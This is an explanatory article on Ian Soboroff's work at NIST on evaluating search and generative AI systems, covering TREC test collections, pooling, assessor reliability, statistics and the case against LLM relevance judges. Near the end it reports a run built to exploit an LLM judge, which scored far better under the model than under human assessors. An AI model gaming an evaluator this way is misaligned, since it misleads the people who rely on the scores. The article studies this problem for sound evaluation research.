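# Ian Soboroff of NIST on how to evaluate generative AI systems

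## Ian Soboroff's work and how a test collection is made

Ian Soboroff is a computer scientist who leads the Retrieval Group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. The group runs shared tests of systems that find information. For most of its history, it tested search engines. Since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), it has also tested systems that look up documents and write an answer from them. Soboroff specializes in how to build these tests and how reliable their scores are.

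Soboroff took his doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), under Charles Nicholas. On his résumé from those years, he dates the degree to 2000 and lists his dissertation as *Combining Content-Based and Collaborative Filtering*. Content-based filtering recommends a document because its words resemble those of documents the reader liked before, while collaborative filtering recommends it because readers with similar tastes liked it. The two methods complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend a new document that nobody has rated, and content-based filtering cannot distinguish a good document from a poor one on the same subject.

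As a student he also led the university's team in one task of the 1999 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search systems. According to his university web page, he joined NIST's Retrieval Group in June 2001. NIST's *Ian Soboroff (Fed)* (2019), a staff page last updated in June 2026, lists him as the group's leader, and NIST's *How to TREC* names him as TREC's program manager.

TREC gives every group that signs up the same documents and questions, then scores what their systems return. It consists of tracks, each built around one search problem. Twenty-two groups took part in 1992 and 121 in 2011; the 2025 edition drew 73 groups from 23 countries to ten tracks, according to Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*. TREC has no winner, and NIST forbids participants to use their results in advertising. A track produces a test collection, which other researchers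 can use for years. The collection has three parts: a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what a searcher wants to know), and the relevance judgments, or qrels, which record the documents that a system should retrieve for each topic.

The alternative would be to watch real people use each system. Voorhees argues in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that test collections let researchers control the effects of different system settings, which makes experiments more powerful and cheaper than tests with users. The method goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, who compared ways of indexing technical literature in the 1960s, in what became known as the Cranfield experiments. His collection held 1,400 abstracts in aeronautical engineering and 225 topics, with a judgment for every pairing, about 315,000 in all. TREC kept Cleverdon's design, but its collections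 are too large for people to judge every pair.

### Documents and topics

The documents should be a fair sample of what people will search in real use, with the same mix of subjects, styles and formats. The first TREC collections held between half a million and a million documents, mostly newspaper and newswire stories. Later ones included web pages, email, recorded speech and video clips.

A fair sample of the web is harder to define, because pages link to one another and search engines use the links. Critics said web test collections were too small to be realistic. In *Do TREC Web Collections Look Like the Web?* (2002), Soboroff checked this complaint against WT10g, the collection that TREC's web track used in 2000 and 2001. Its builders had selected whole servers from a 1997 crawl, favoring those with many links between them, until they had 1.69 million pages. Soboroff compared its link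 structure with that of two crawls by the search engine AltaVista, each more than a hundred times larger, which Andrei Broder and colleagues had already mapped. He did the same for .GOV, a newer collection from a plain crawl of US government sites.

On the web as a whole, the number of links per page follows a power law, meaning that the share of pages with *d* links is proportional to 1/*d*^*x*. Broder's team had found an exponent *x* of 2.1 for incoming links, and Soboroff found 2.03 in WT10g. His other comparisons concern how links connect the pages. In the table, the "core" is the largest set of pages in which a reader can get from any page to any other by following links.

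| | WT10g | .GOV | AltaVista crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for outgoing links | 2.49 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Pages joined in one piece, ignoring link direction | 91% | all but 154 pages | 91% |
| Pages in the core | 29.4% | 73.2% | 28% |
| Pages leading into the core / reachable from it | 270,059 / 456,059 | 144,637 / 151,790 | roughly equal |

Soboroff concluded that both collections keep the structure of the larger web. The figures support this better for WT10g than for .GOV, whose core makes up more than twice the share it should. WT10g also has a flaw, shown in the last row, which he traced to the choice of whole servers. A server in the core brings along many pages that the core links to but few that link into it. He left open whether any of this changes how well search systems score, and he knew of no one who had measured how much spam a test collection contained.

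Topics come next. TREC distinguishes a topic from a query, which is what a system feeds to its search engine, so that groups can try different ways of turning topics into queries. A topic traditionally has a number, a title, a one-sentence description and a narrative that explains which documents count as relevant. *Test Collections*, a set of lecture slides from UMBC, reproduces topic 351, on oil exploration near the Falkland Islands. The topic's narrative excludes documents about exploration in continental South America. NIST hires and trains assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, both to write topics and to judge documents. When topics come from outside, such as from a search engine's logs, the organizers discard those with too many or too few relevant documents in the collection.

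### Runs, pools and judgments

Participants usually have two or three weeks to submit their results after receiving the topics. A run is one system's output for all the topics, typically the 1,000 documents it ranks highest for each topic. Groups must say whether a run is automatic or manual. A run is manual if it involved any human help, from a small change to the query to several rounds of rewriting it after reading the results.

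Someone must then decide which documents are relevant to each topic. Fifty topics and half a million documents make 25 million pairs, which would take one assessor about a hundred working years at thirty seconds a pair. TREC avoids this by pooling, a technique that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. NIST merges the top documents from many runs, often the first 100 for each topic, and removes the duplicates. The assessor judges only the documents in this pool, and the scoring software counts every other document as not relevant.

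Pooling greatly reduces how much assessors have to read. For one email search task in 2005, Craswell, de Vries and Soboroff, in *Overview of the TREC-2005 Enterprise Track*, pooled the top 50 messages from three runs by each group. Fourteen groups took part, so the pool for each topic could have held up to 2,100 messages, but the systems found so many of the same ones that the average pool held 529. Assessors therefore read about one in 375 of the email archive's 198,394 pages for each topic. The procedure assumes that many different systems will together rank nearly all the relevant documents near the top, which can fail to happen when a pool is shallow for the size of the collection.

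Assessors usually judge a document relevant if they would use anything in it for a report on the topic. The person who wrote the topic normally judges its pool, since that person knows best what the topic was meant to cover. Early TREC judgments were yes or no, but most are now graded. One multilingual track in 2025 had four levels, from "not relevant" to "very valuable", which was for documents that the writer would cite early in the report.

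Making relevance judgments is the expensive step. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, which gives his own views and not NIST's, Soboroff (2024) estimates that judging for a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. That is 12 to 24 person-weeks, not counting training, supervision or the software for recording judgments. The work also takes technical and managerial experience, which Soboroff gives as the reason the field runs shared campaigns instead of leaving every laboratory to build its own collection.

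### Scores and rankings

Once the judgments are made, a program can score any run. NIST's program, trec_eval, reports about 85 numbers, most of them derived from precision and recall. Suppose a topic has four relevant documents, and a system returns ten documents that include three of the four, at ranks 1, 3 and 6.

| Measure | Definition | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the retrieved documents that are relevant | 3/10 = 0.30 |
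| Recall | Share of the relevant documents that the system retrieved | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Average precision | Mean of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, with zero for any the system missed | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 0)/4 = 0.54 |
| nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) | Sum of the documents' grades, each divided by log₂(rank + 1), as a share of the sum for the best possible order | 1.86/2.56 = 0.72 |

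Precision and recall don't depend on the order of the ten documents. Average precision and nDCG are higher when relevant documents come first, and nDCG can also use graded judgments (the example gives each relevant document a grade of 1). Because there are only four relevant documents, no system could score above 0.40 for precision at ten. Such scores therefore mean little on their own. TREC averages them over all the topics, giving each topic equal weight, and ranks the systems by these averages.

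When researchers change something about a test, they usually want to preserve that order. To find out whether a cheaper set of judgments is good enough, they rank the same systems with the old judgments and the new, and compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems the rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if one ranking is A, B, C, D and the other is A, C, B, D, there are six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

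With more systems, a single swap changes tau less. In the 2005 email task, Craswell and colleagues scored 57 runs twice, once counting any message on the subject and once counting only those that argued for or against something. Tau was 0.893, so about 85 of the 1,596 pairs changed order. Tau does not distinguish swaps at the top of the ranking, where they change which system looks best, from swaps near the bottom. Soboroff mentions variants that give more weight to the top, and one that would count a swap only if the two systems differ significantly.

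### The Cranfield assumptions and the tracks that dropped them

Everything so far depends on a simplified picture of search. Soboroff lists the assumptions that TREC inherited from Cranfield:

- The documents and the searcher's need stay fixed.
- Every document has a label, relevant or not, for every query.
- Relevance means being about the same subject.
- The relevance of one document does not depend on any other.
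- The searcher asks one query and gets one ranked list.
- The judgments represent the people who would use the system.

Pooling already gives up the second. Soboroff sees TREC as a community effort to challenge the rest, and the tracks he helped run support that view. *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*, by Robertson and Soboroff, describes a task that replaced the fixed collection with a stream: systems accepted or rejected news stories one at a time in date order and could not go back. The novelty track of 2002 to 2004 asked for sentences that were both relevant and new, so the value of a sentence depended on what the reader had already seen, as Soboroff and Harman (2005) explain in *Novelty Detection*. In the enterprise track, systems searched an organization's public web pages and email for a known message, the two sides of an argument or an expert on a subject, so the right answer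 could be a person. The blog track, which Ounis, Macdonald and Soboroff (2008) describe in *On the TREC Blog Track*, required a post to express an opinion about a named target, not just discuss it. In the microblog track of 2011, according to NIST's *Overview*, systems listed relevant tweets from newest to oldest as of the moment of the query, so the right answer depended on when the query was made. In Knowledge Base Acceleration, systems watched a stream of web text for facts that called for an update to the profile of a person or organization, and the information need changed as the profile grew. Dynamic Domain, built for professional searchers such as police officers and patent examiners, replaced the single list with repeated rounds in which a system showed a few documents, received feedback and searched again. The news track gave systems a newspaper article and asked for others that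 would provide background for its reader, so relevance meant useful context. In Incident Streams, systems labeled social media messages in emergencies by urgency and the kind of information they held, producing labels for rescue services instead of a ranking.

Dropping an assumption usually meant new scoring or new judging. A filtering system returns no ranking, so Robertson and Soboroff could not use average precision. One of their two main measures gave 2 points for each relevant story accepted and took away 1 for each irrelevant one. If a story has probability *p* of being relevant, accepting it earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is above one third, so a system should send the user only stories above that threshold. Losses on one bad topic could outweigh the gains on any number of good ones, so the organizers had to scale the scores and cap the losses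 at a fixed level.

The problem in the enterprise track was that NIST's assessors lacked the background to judge its documents, which came from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets technical standards for the web. For the email discussions, the participating groups wrote the topics and judged the pools themselves.

Soboroff and Harman advised against using the data from the novelty track's first year. To save money, NIST had reused 50 old topics, and most of the assessors who marked the sentences had neither written those topics nor chosen the relevant documents. They marked a median of 2% of the sentences as relevant and counted 93% of those as new, so systems had almost no repeated sentences to separate from the new ones. For 2003 the assessors wrote their own topics, chose 25 relevant documents for each and worked through them in date order. The median share of relevant sentences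 rose to 39%, and 68% of those were new.

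## Checking whether human relevance judgments can be trusted

Two people with the same question will disagree about which documents answer it, so every test collection has a milder form of the assessor problem seen in the novelty track. A collection can also give unreliable results if its pool missed relevant documents or if it has too few topics to tell two systems apart. Soboroff has worked on all three problems.

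### Changing the assessor

Ellen Voorhees of NIST published the best-known experiment on disagreement in 1998. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, she describes collecting three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from the fourth TREC. Each topic had its usual assessor and two others, and 14 people took part in all, according to NIST's slides on the experiment. Pairs of assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

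Voorhees then ranked the systems using different combinations of these judgments. The systems' scores changed with the assessor, but NIST reports a mean tau of 0.938 between the rankings, which means that only about three pairs of systems in a hundred changed order. Voorhees (2000) concluded in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that TREC collections are reliable for comparing systems.

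*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeats the experiment on the 2019 deep learning track, a test of neural search systems. Two new annotators judged every topic. As before, they often disagreed with the official judgments, but the system rankings stayed stable. The researchers also scored the annotators' choices as if they were system runs, and the collection could no longer distinguish the best systems from the annotators. The researchers estimate that nDCG over the first ten results has a realistic upper limit of about 0.81 on this collection. A higher score may only mean that a system has learned the original assessor's preferences.

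Voorhees found similar stability with other groups of assessors. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, a study that Soboroff co-wrote, tested wider gaps in expertise. They compared three grades of judge:

- Gold judges wrote the topics and were experts in the search task.
- Silver judges were experts in the task but had not written the topics.
- Bronze judges were neither.

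Agreement between the groups was low, and this time the rankings changed too. The differences were small but consistent, and averaging over topics cancels random disagreement but not a consistent shift. The published abstract says that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts. The abstract in NIST's record of the study is milder and says they are acceptable "with some caution". Both say gold judges are preferable, although the gold judges covered only 33 topics and the bronze judges covered 50.

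### Choosing the relevant documents at random

Voorhees's result surprised Soboroff, who wondered how far judgments could move toward random before the rankings broke down. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) pooled the top documents from each run as usual. Instead of using human judgments, they labeled some of the documents relevant at random and scored the runs against those labels. Sakai and Lin (2010) report in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments* that the study used data from TRECs 3 to 8.

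The random labels preserved a surprising amount of the official order. Tau was between 0.39 and 0.52 in the five TRECs that *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* (Aslam and Savell, 2003) examined, so the two rankings agreed on 70% to 76% of pairs, compared with the half expected by chance. But the best systems ranked among the worst under the random labels.

Aslam and Savell suspected that the method was measuring popularity. To check, they calculated the similarity between each pair of systems by dividing the number of documents that both retrieved by the number that at least one retrieved. They then ranked the systems by their average similarity to all the others, again without using any judgments.

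| Kendall's tau between | TREC-3 | TREC-5 | TREC-6 | TREC-7 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels and official ranking | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Similarity and official ranking | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random labels and similarity | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Random labels match the similarity ranking far better than they match the official one. Popularity is a rough guide to relevance because systems tend to find the same relevant documents. Soboroff notes that in TREC-8 an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document, and only 3 retrieved each nonrelevant one. Popularity fails as a guide for very good systems, which find relevant documents that the others miss, and for very bad ones, which return nonrelevant documents that the others don't, so both look unusual.

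Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues (2010), in *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation*, retested methods of this kind on sixteen TREC data sets and found that how well they work varies by topic. Sakai and Lin meant only to give participants a forecast of the ranking before the assessors start work. Misplacing the best systems would be unacceptable in a final ranking.

### Relevant documents outside the pool

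Even perfect assessors can judge only the documents they see, so a new system may lose credit for relevant documents that no run put in the pool. In 1998, Justin Zobel devised a check for this, now known as the leave-out-uniques test. It simulates what would have happened if one group had not taken part. The tester deletes the relevant documents that only this group's runs had added to the pool, scores the runs again, and compares the new scores with the originals. If the scores barely change, the collection would probably have been fair to a system that had not contributed to the pool.

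*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, including Soboroff and Voorhees, 2007) collects earlier results from this test. The average change was 0.8% for the main TREC-8 collection and 2.2% for TREC-3, no more than a change of assessors can cause. Two cross-language collections had larger changes, of 6.3% and 8.0%. However, the test misses problems when every group uses much the same system, because few documents are then unique to any one group.

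Buckley and colleagues began with an odd result from 2005, when two TREC tracks reused 50 old topics with AQUAINT, a new collection of about a million newswire stories. The pool took the top 55 documents per topic from each of 50 varied runs. For one of these runs, Buckley had built each topic's query from the 250 terms most frequent in the documents already judged relevant to that topic in an older collection. The run scored only slightly above the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Without those 405, its mean average precision (MAP) would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of 24%. The next largest loss for any run was 12%.

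The other runs had relied more on the words in the topic titles. To measure this, the researchers calculated the share of relevant documents that contained each title word, then averaged the shares over each topic's words and then over topics. A topic with two title words, one in 80% of the relevant documents and the other in 60%, scores 0.70. AQUAINT scored 0.719, against 0.588 for the older collection with the same topics, and its score was higher for 48 of the 50 topics. The relevant documents that only Buckley's run had found scored 0.530.

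The bias comes from the size of the collection. Search systems sensibly rank documents with the title words first, and a larger collection has more of these documents. If the pool depth stays the same, they eventually fill the pool and crowd out relevant documents that use different words.

| Collection | Documents | Share of pool judged relevant | Average change in leave-out-uniques test | Title-word score |
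|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older collection with AQUAINT's topics | 528,155 | 5.5% | not given | 0.588 |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% | 0.719 |
| TREC-8, mostly news | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.688 |
| TREC-8, web pages | 250,000 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 0.850 |
| Terabyte track, 2004 | 25,000,000 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 0.889 |
| Terabyte track, 2005 | 25,000,000 | 23.0% | 3.9% | 0.898 |

A high title-word score does not prove bias. The TREC-8 web collection scores much higher than the other TREC-8 collection, which has the same topics. But when the researchers searched the web collection for missed documents with a run like Buckley's, they found fewer than one new relevant document per topic. They had only circumstantial evidence of bias in the terabyte track. Nearly all its runs searched with title words, which would explain why the leave-out-uniques test found so little wrong in 2005.

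Despite this bias, comparisons among systems that contributed to the pool are still fair. A claim that a new system beats published TREC results is also valid, since missing judgments can only lower the new system's score. But a good new method may look no better than the old ones because the best documents it finds are outside the pool.

Deeper pools would help, but NIST could not afford pools deep enough for 25 million pages. In the 2006 terabyte track, assessors judged a shallow pool, and Soboroff (2007) used their judgments to draw a random sample of further documents for them to judge. The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

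Another approach uses the judgments made so far to choose which run supplies the next document. Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, found that this can be unfair if the judging budget is small. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100, and the method kept drawing from that run until that run had supplied a third of the relevant documents found. She concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible one.

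### Old collections and neural search

Neural search models raise the same worry because they can match a document to a query even when the two share few words, so they might find the documents that older pools missed. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) raised this concern about collections built before such models existed.

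In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested TREC-8, a collection built in 1999. They ran three neural models and two versions of BM25, a standard formula based on matching words. They pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 runs that had not contributed to the original pool. The new pool contained 3,842 unjudged documents, and new assessors found only 158 of them relevant. Eighteen of the 50 topics gained no new relevant documents.

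The researchers then ranked 134 runs with the old judgments and with the expanded set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.9933 for MAP, with about 30 of 8,911 pairs of runs changing order, and 0.9991 for precision at ten. Rankings on single topics could change more. On one hard topic, a neural run rose 53 places when its average precision went from 0.0022 to 0.0188, because most systems had scored close to zero.

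One objection is that the neural models were weak. The researchers had trained them on other data and did not adapt them to news stories, and two of the three scored below plain BM25. A better model might find more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues accept this but think it unlikely to matter, because a system would get an unfair score only if it found many such documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, on many topics.

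The study also shows that TREC-8 is good because of how its pool was built. The pool took the top 100 documents from 71 runs, including several in which people had searched with great care. These manual runs alone had contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. When the researchers removed those documents and pooled the new runs instead, they recovered fewer than 100 of them. Yilmaz and colleagues were concerned with shallow pools, while Voorhees and colleagues claim only that TREC-8, and probably collections built like it, can be reused, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

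Newer collections often lack that depth. When the deep learning track enlarged its collection in 2021, the number of relevant results grew so much that NIST ran out of judging budget before finding a reasonably complete set of them, according to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025). The next year, the organizers changed the design to reduce the number of relevant results per query.

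### A collection that grew during a pandemic

TREC-COVID could not wait for a finished collection. It began in April 2020, when researchers were publishing on the new virus faster than anyone could read, and it ran in five rounds. Each round added articles and topics to those of the round before. The topics came from the search logs of medical libraries, and people with biomedical training made the judgments. Voorhees gives these approximate totals:

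| Round (2020) | Articles | Topics | Judgments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April | 47,000 | 30 | 8,500 |
| 2, May | 60,000 | 35 | 20,000 |
| 3, May–June | 128,000 | 40 | 33,000 |
| 4, June–July | 158,000 | 45 | 46,000 |
| 5, July–August | 191,000 | 50 | 69,000 |

Teams could learn from earlier judgments, so a system could have scored well by returning documents already known to be relevant. To prevent this, the organizers removed every document that assessors had judged for a topic before scoring the next round. But each round's scores then depended on its own shallow pool.

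Voorhees also checked the early rankings directly by rescoring the first round's runs after the second round had added its judgments. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.95 for MAP, but one run fell 19 places. For precision at five, tau was about the same and one run fell 33 places. The early rankings were therefore sound overall but unreliable for some systems.

For some topics in the final collection, almost three quarters of the judged documents are relevant. Buckley and colleagues treated a high proportion like this as a sign of bias, but the collection passed Voorhees's stability tests. She points out that assessors had judged about 1% of the whole collection for some topics, a very large share, and that partly relevant articles counted as relevant.

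### Telling two systems apart

Even if the judgments are sound, the gap between two systems' scores may depend on which topics happened to be in the test, and a confidence interval shows how much. If *d* is the mean difference over *n* topics and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% interval is *d* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *t* comes from a standard table and is close to 2.

For example, suppose the mean difference is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 50 topics, the margin is 2.01 × 0.10/√50, or 0.028, and the interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.058. The first system is probably better, though perhaps by very little. With 27 topics, the same difference gives an interval from about −0.010 to 0.070, so the second system could be better.

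In *Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures*, Soboroff (2014) recommends confidence intervals over significance tests because a statistically significant result can still be too small for any user to notice. One TREC-8 run in his paper has a MAP of 0.2175 and a confidence interval from 0.149 to 0.286. In the 2022 study of the same collection, the runs ranked 50th and 96th both scored inside that range. Intervals on the difference between two systems are narrower because both systems are tested on the same easy and hard topics.

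He also tested how reliable the intervals are. For each of 691 runs from eight collections, he drew new sets of topics at random from the run's scores and counted how often the interval contained the run's actual mean. The formula above, applied to a single run's scores, gave intervals that contained the mean about 94% to 95% of the time. A simpler method, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled means and needs no statistical tables, did equally well.

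Using several collections can settle a comparison that one collection leaves unresolved, but scores from different collections are not directly comparable. Voorhees calls it invalid even to compare a score from TREC-7 with one from TREC-8. Soboroff's answer is meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine the results of clinical trials. A common version divides the difference between two systems in each collection by its standard deviation, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the two results in the example came from separate collections, each would have a standardized difference of 0.3. Combining them gives an interval from about 0.08 to 0.52, so the 27-topic result adds evidence of a difference even though it was inconclusive alone. This assumes the true difference is the same in both collections; if it varies, the interval should be wider.

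Soboroff has also studied searches with very few relevant documents, such as a search for a company's homepage, where only one page is relevant. Average precision is then 1 divided by the rank of that page, so one irrelevant result above it lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. With twenty relevant documents, the same mistake lowers the score only to 0.87. A system that misses the page scores zero. In the 2014 study, the intervals that failed were mostly for runs with zeros on nearly every topic, because many of the random samples contained only zeros. Scores that vary this much also require more topics. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.10, a test would need about 450 topics to match the precision that 50 gave before.

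## Whether a language model may write the answer key

A test with 450 topics needs nine times as much judging as one with 50, and judging is already the expensive step. A large language model can do it far more cheaply. For each document in the pool, the researcher prompts the model with the topic and the document and asks for a relevance grade. Paul Thomas and colleagues tried this on results from a commercial search engine and reported that the model's labels were more accurate than those of any third-party labeler.

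Soboroff cites that result but still advises against the practice. In 2024 he gave the keynote at a workshop on LLM judges at SIGIR, a leading research conference on search, and in 2025 a journal published his article based on the talk, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He objects to having a language model write the answer key, which is what a test scores a system's output against. In a TREC-style test, the answer key is the set of relevance judgments.

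### Judging and retrieving as one prediction

A search engine predicts which documents are relevant to a topic. Soboroff points out that an assessor does too. She decides whether she would use a document in a report, but nobody ever writes the report, so her decision is a well-informed prediction. Evaluators compare the two sets of predictions and treat one as the truth. They could just as well treat the system's output as the truth and score the assessor against it. A score therefore measures how closely a system matches the answer key. In Soboroff's 2001 random-label study, a poor key made the best systems look like the worst.

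Soboroff argues that if people believed a model was a good judge of relevance, they would simply use it as the search engine. One objection is that a large model might be too slow to search millions of documents but still a fair judge of smaller, faster models, because a judge reads only a few hundred documents per topic. Soboroff regards speed as an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will probably solve. Even now, a system can find 100 passages with a faster method and have the LLM rank them. The system and the judge may then be the same model reading the same passages.

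### The ceiling on scores

Soboroff states the consequence as a theorem about ideal rankings, which place every document the key counts as relevant ahead of all the others. If a measure gives its highest score to rankings of this kind, no ranking can score higher than the ideal one for that key. He proves this by contradiction. A ranking that scored higher would have to contain relevant documents that the ideal ranking lacks, but the ideal ranking already has every document the key counts as relevant, and any other document adds nothing to the score.

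The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the measures. Its awkward result is that relevant documents missing from the answer key earn no credit, just like those outside a pool, so a system that finds them looks the same as one that made ordinary mistakes.

Suppose an LLM judge marks documents A, B, C and D as relevant to a topic, while the person who wrote the topic would mark A, B, C and E. Three systems return four documents each.

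| System | Documents returned | Precision at four, LLM key | Precision at four, person's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Y | A, B, C, E | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Z | A, B, G, H | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y found exactly what the person wanted, but the LLM key ranks it below X. X may have scored perfectly because it uses the same model as the judge. Only the top two systems swap places, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Adding seven more weak systems that both keys rank the same way would raise tau to (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, even though the LLM key would still wrongly rank X above Y.

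Soboroff expects the problem to grow as models improve. Developers build search systems from the most advanced LLMs, which evaluators are also most likely to use as judges. A system that improved on its judge would lose points for doing so, and he predicts that each new model will score lower than the model that wrote the key.

That prediction holds for systems close to the judge's own level, but a ceiling alone does not mean the key misranks systems well below it. For example, both keys rank Z last, and if Z's developers replaced G with C, its precision would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 under both. For weaker systems, it matters more whether the judge's mistakes favor some of them over others.

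Soboroff says that human answer keys impose a ceiling too, because assessors make mistakes and a second assessor would score less than perfectly against the first. The new annotators in *Variations in Relevance Judgments* scored less than perfectly against the original assessors, and the best systems had already matched the new annotators. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a person's key to a model's. Soboroff prefers a person's key on the separate premise that search systems exist to extend people's ability to understand information, which makes human performance the right ideal. Someone who thought a model's judgments were better than an assessor's would reject that premise but could still accept the theorem.

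Soboroff allows LLMs other roles in evaluation, and he lets them write the answer key in one case, when the LLM acting as judge has more information about relevance than the systems it measures. For instance, its developers may have fine-tuned it on human judgments for the test's own topics. In 2007, he and three co-authors trained a simpler classifier on TREC judgments and used it to label documents that nobody had judged. The judge's advantage may not last, since future search models could have TREC's judgments in their training data.

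In a 2025 TREC track that asked systems to predict which LLMs could answer a question well, the judge had similar privileged information. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organizers had planned for NIST's assessors to label the LLMs' answers. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded the LLMs by comparing their answers with NIST's.

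Soboroff also suggests that a model could follow an assessor's work and look for mistakes. It could not simply ask her whether she had meant to choose "relevant", because people tend to trust computers more than they should. LLM labels may also serve as noisy training data, a use that does not involve deciding which system is better.

### UMBRELA against NIST's assessors

Soboroff also co-authored a study that reached the opposite conclusion. It tested UMBRELA, an open-source version of the judge that Thomas and colleagues had described. UMBRELA prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade a passage from 0 to 3, without giving it any examples. Its developers had already compared its grades with human judgments from five years of TREC's deep learning track (*UMBRELA*, 2024).

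*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), by Shivani Upadhyay, Soboroff and six others, used new topics from TREC 2024, which GPT-4o could not have seen in training. The topics came from a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches documents and a language model writes a cited answer from them. The study covered only the search step, with 77 runs from 19 teams. UMBRELA, which uses GPT-4o to judge relevance, judged all 301 topics. NIST's assessors judged 27 topics in the usual way. For another 29, they judged a pool that UMBRELA had already filtered, and for 30 more they edited UMBRELA's grades.

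On the 27 fully manual topics, tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring the effectiveness of whole runs. In their results, the two mixed procedures did not appear to bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual ones.

Agreement was much weaker on single topics, where tau averaged 0.55. UMBRELA was also more lenient. In an average pool of about 330 passages, the assessors gave the lowest grade to 172, and UMBRELA gave it to 108.

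A tau of 0.89 means that five or six in every hundred pairs of systems change order. The study had no second assessor to show how much another person's judgments would have changed the ranking, but in Voorhees's experiment on an older collection, changing the assessor reordered about three pairs in a hundred. By that rough comparison, UMBRELA did somewhat worse than another person would have.

Upadhyay and colleagues wrote that their work validates LLMs for "academic TREC-style evaluations", a use that Soboroff's article advises against. The article gives only his own views, while the study's conclusion is one he reached jointly with his coauthors. The study also doesn't test his main argument, which concerns systems that match or exceed the judge, because few of the 2024 systems used anything like an LLM judge to rank passages.

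### When systems contain the judge

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz examined that gap in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). In 2023 they had been on a team led by Guglielmo Faggioli that got a tau of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5 but still warned against abandoning human assessors. Clarke and Dietz argue that the new result is no stronger as evidence than the 2023 one. Some of the 2024 systems were so poor that any judge would have put them at the bottom, and those easy comparisons raise tau. Researchers who reuse a test collection usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the top of the ranking.

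They then simulated what would happen if every team adopted the judge. They reordered the passages in each run by UMBRELA's grades, which the track had also used for scoring, and scored the runs again.

| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original runs | Tau after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
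| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

After re-ranking, twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments. The theorem predicts this inflation, because a run sorted by the key used to score it is as close to the ideal ranking as its passages allow. This fault, known as circularity, is scoring a system with a model that the system uses, or with a near copy of that model.

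The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the negative tau. Five systems make only ten pairs, so −0.40 means three pairs kept their order and seven were reversed. When systems score this close together, small changes in the judgments can reorder them. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some differences at the top may be noise, since the human ranking is based on 27 topics and has no error bars. The drop to 0.51 in the original runs has the same weakness. A second assessor might also have reordered the top 20 a good deal.

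The track's real runs give some support to the simulation. A team from Clarke's university submitted one run built to exploit an LLM judge. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under NIST's assessors.

Developers also have honest reasons to build an LLM judge into their systems. Re-ranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the runs under human judgments as well. Another run from the same team used an LLM judge to reorder the track's baseline results, moving them from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking. As an LLM gets better at judging relevance, it becomes more useful inside a search system, so evaluators can rely on it less as an independent check.

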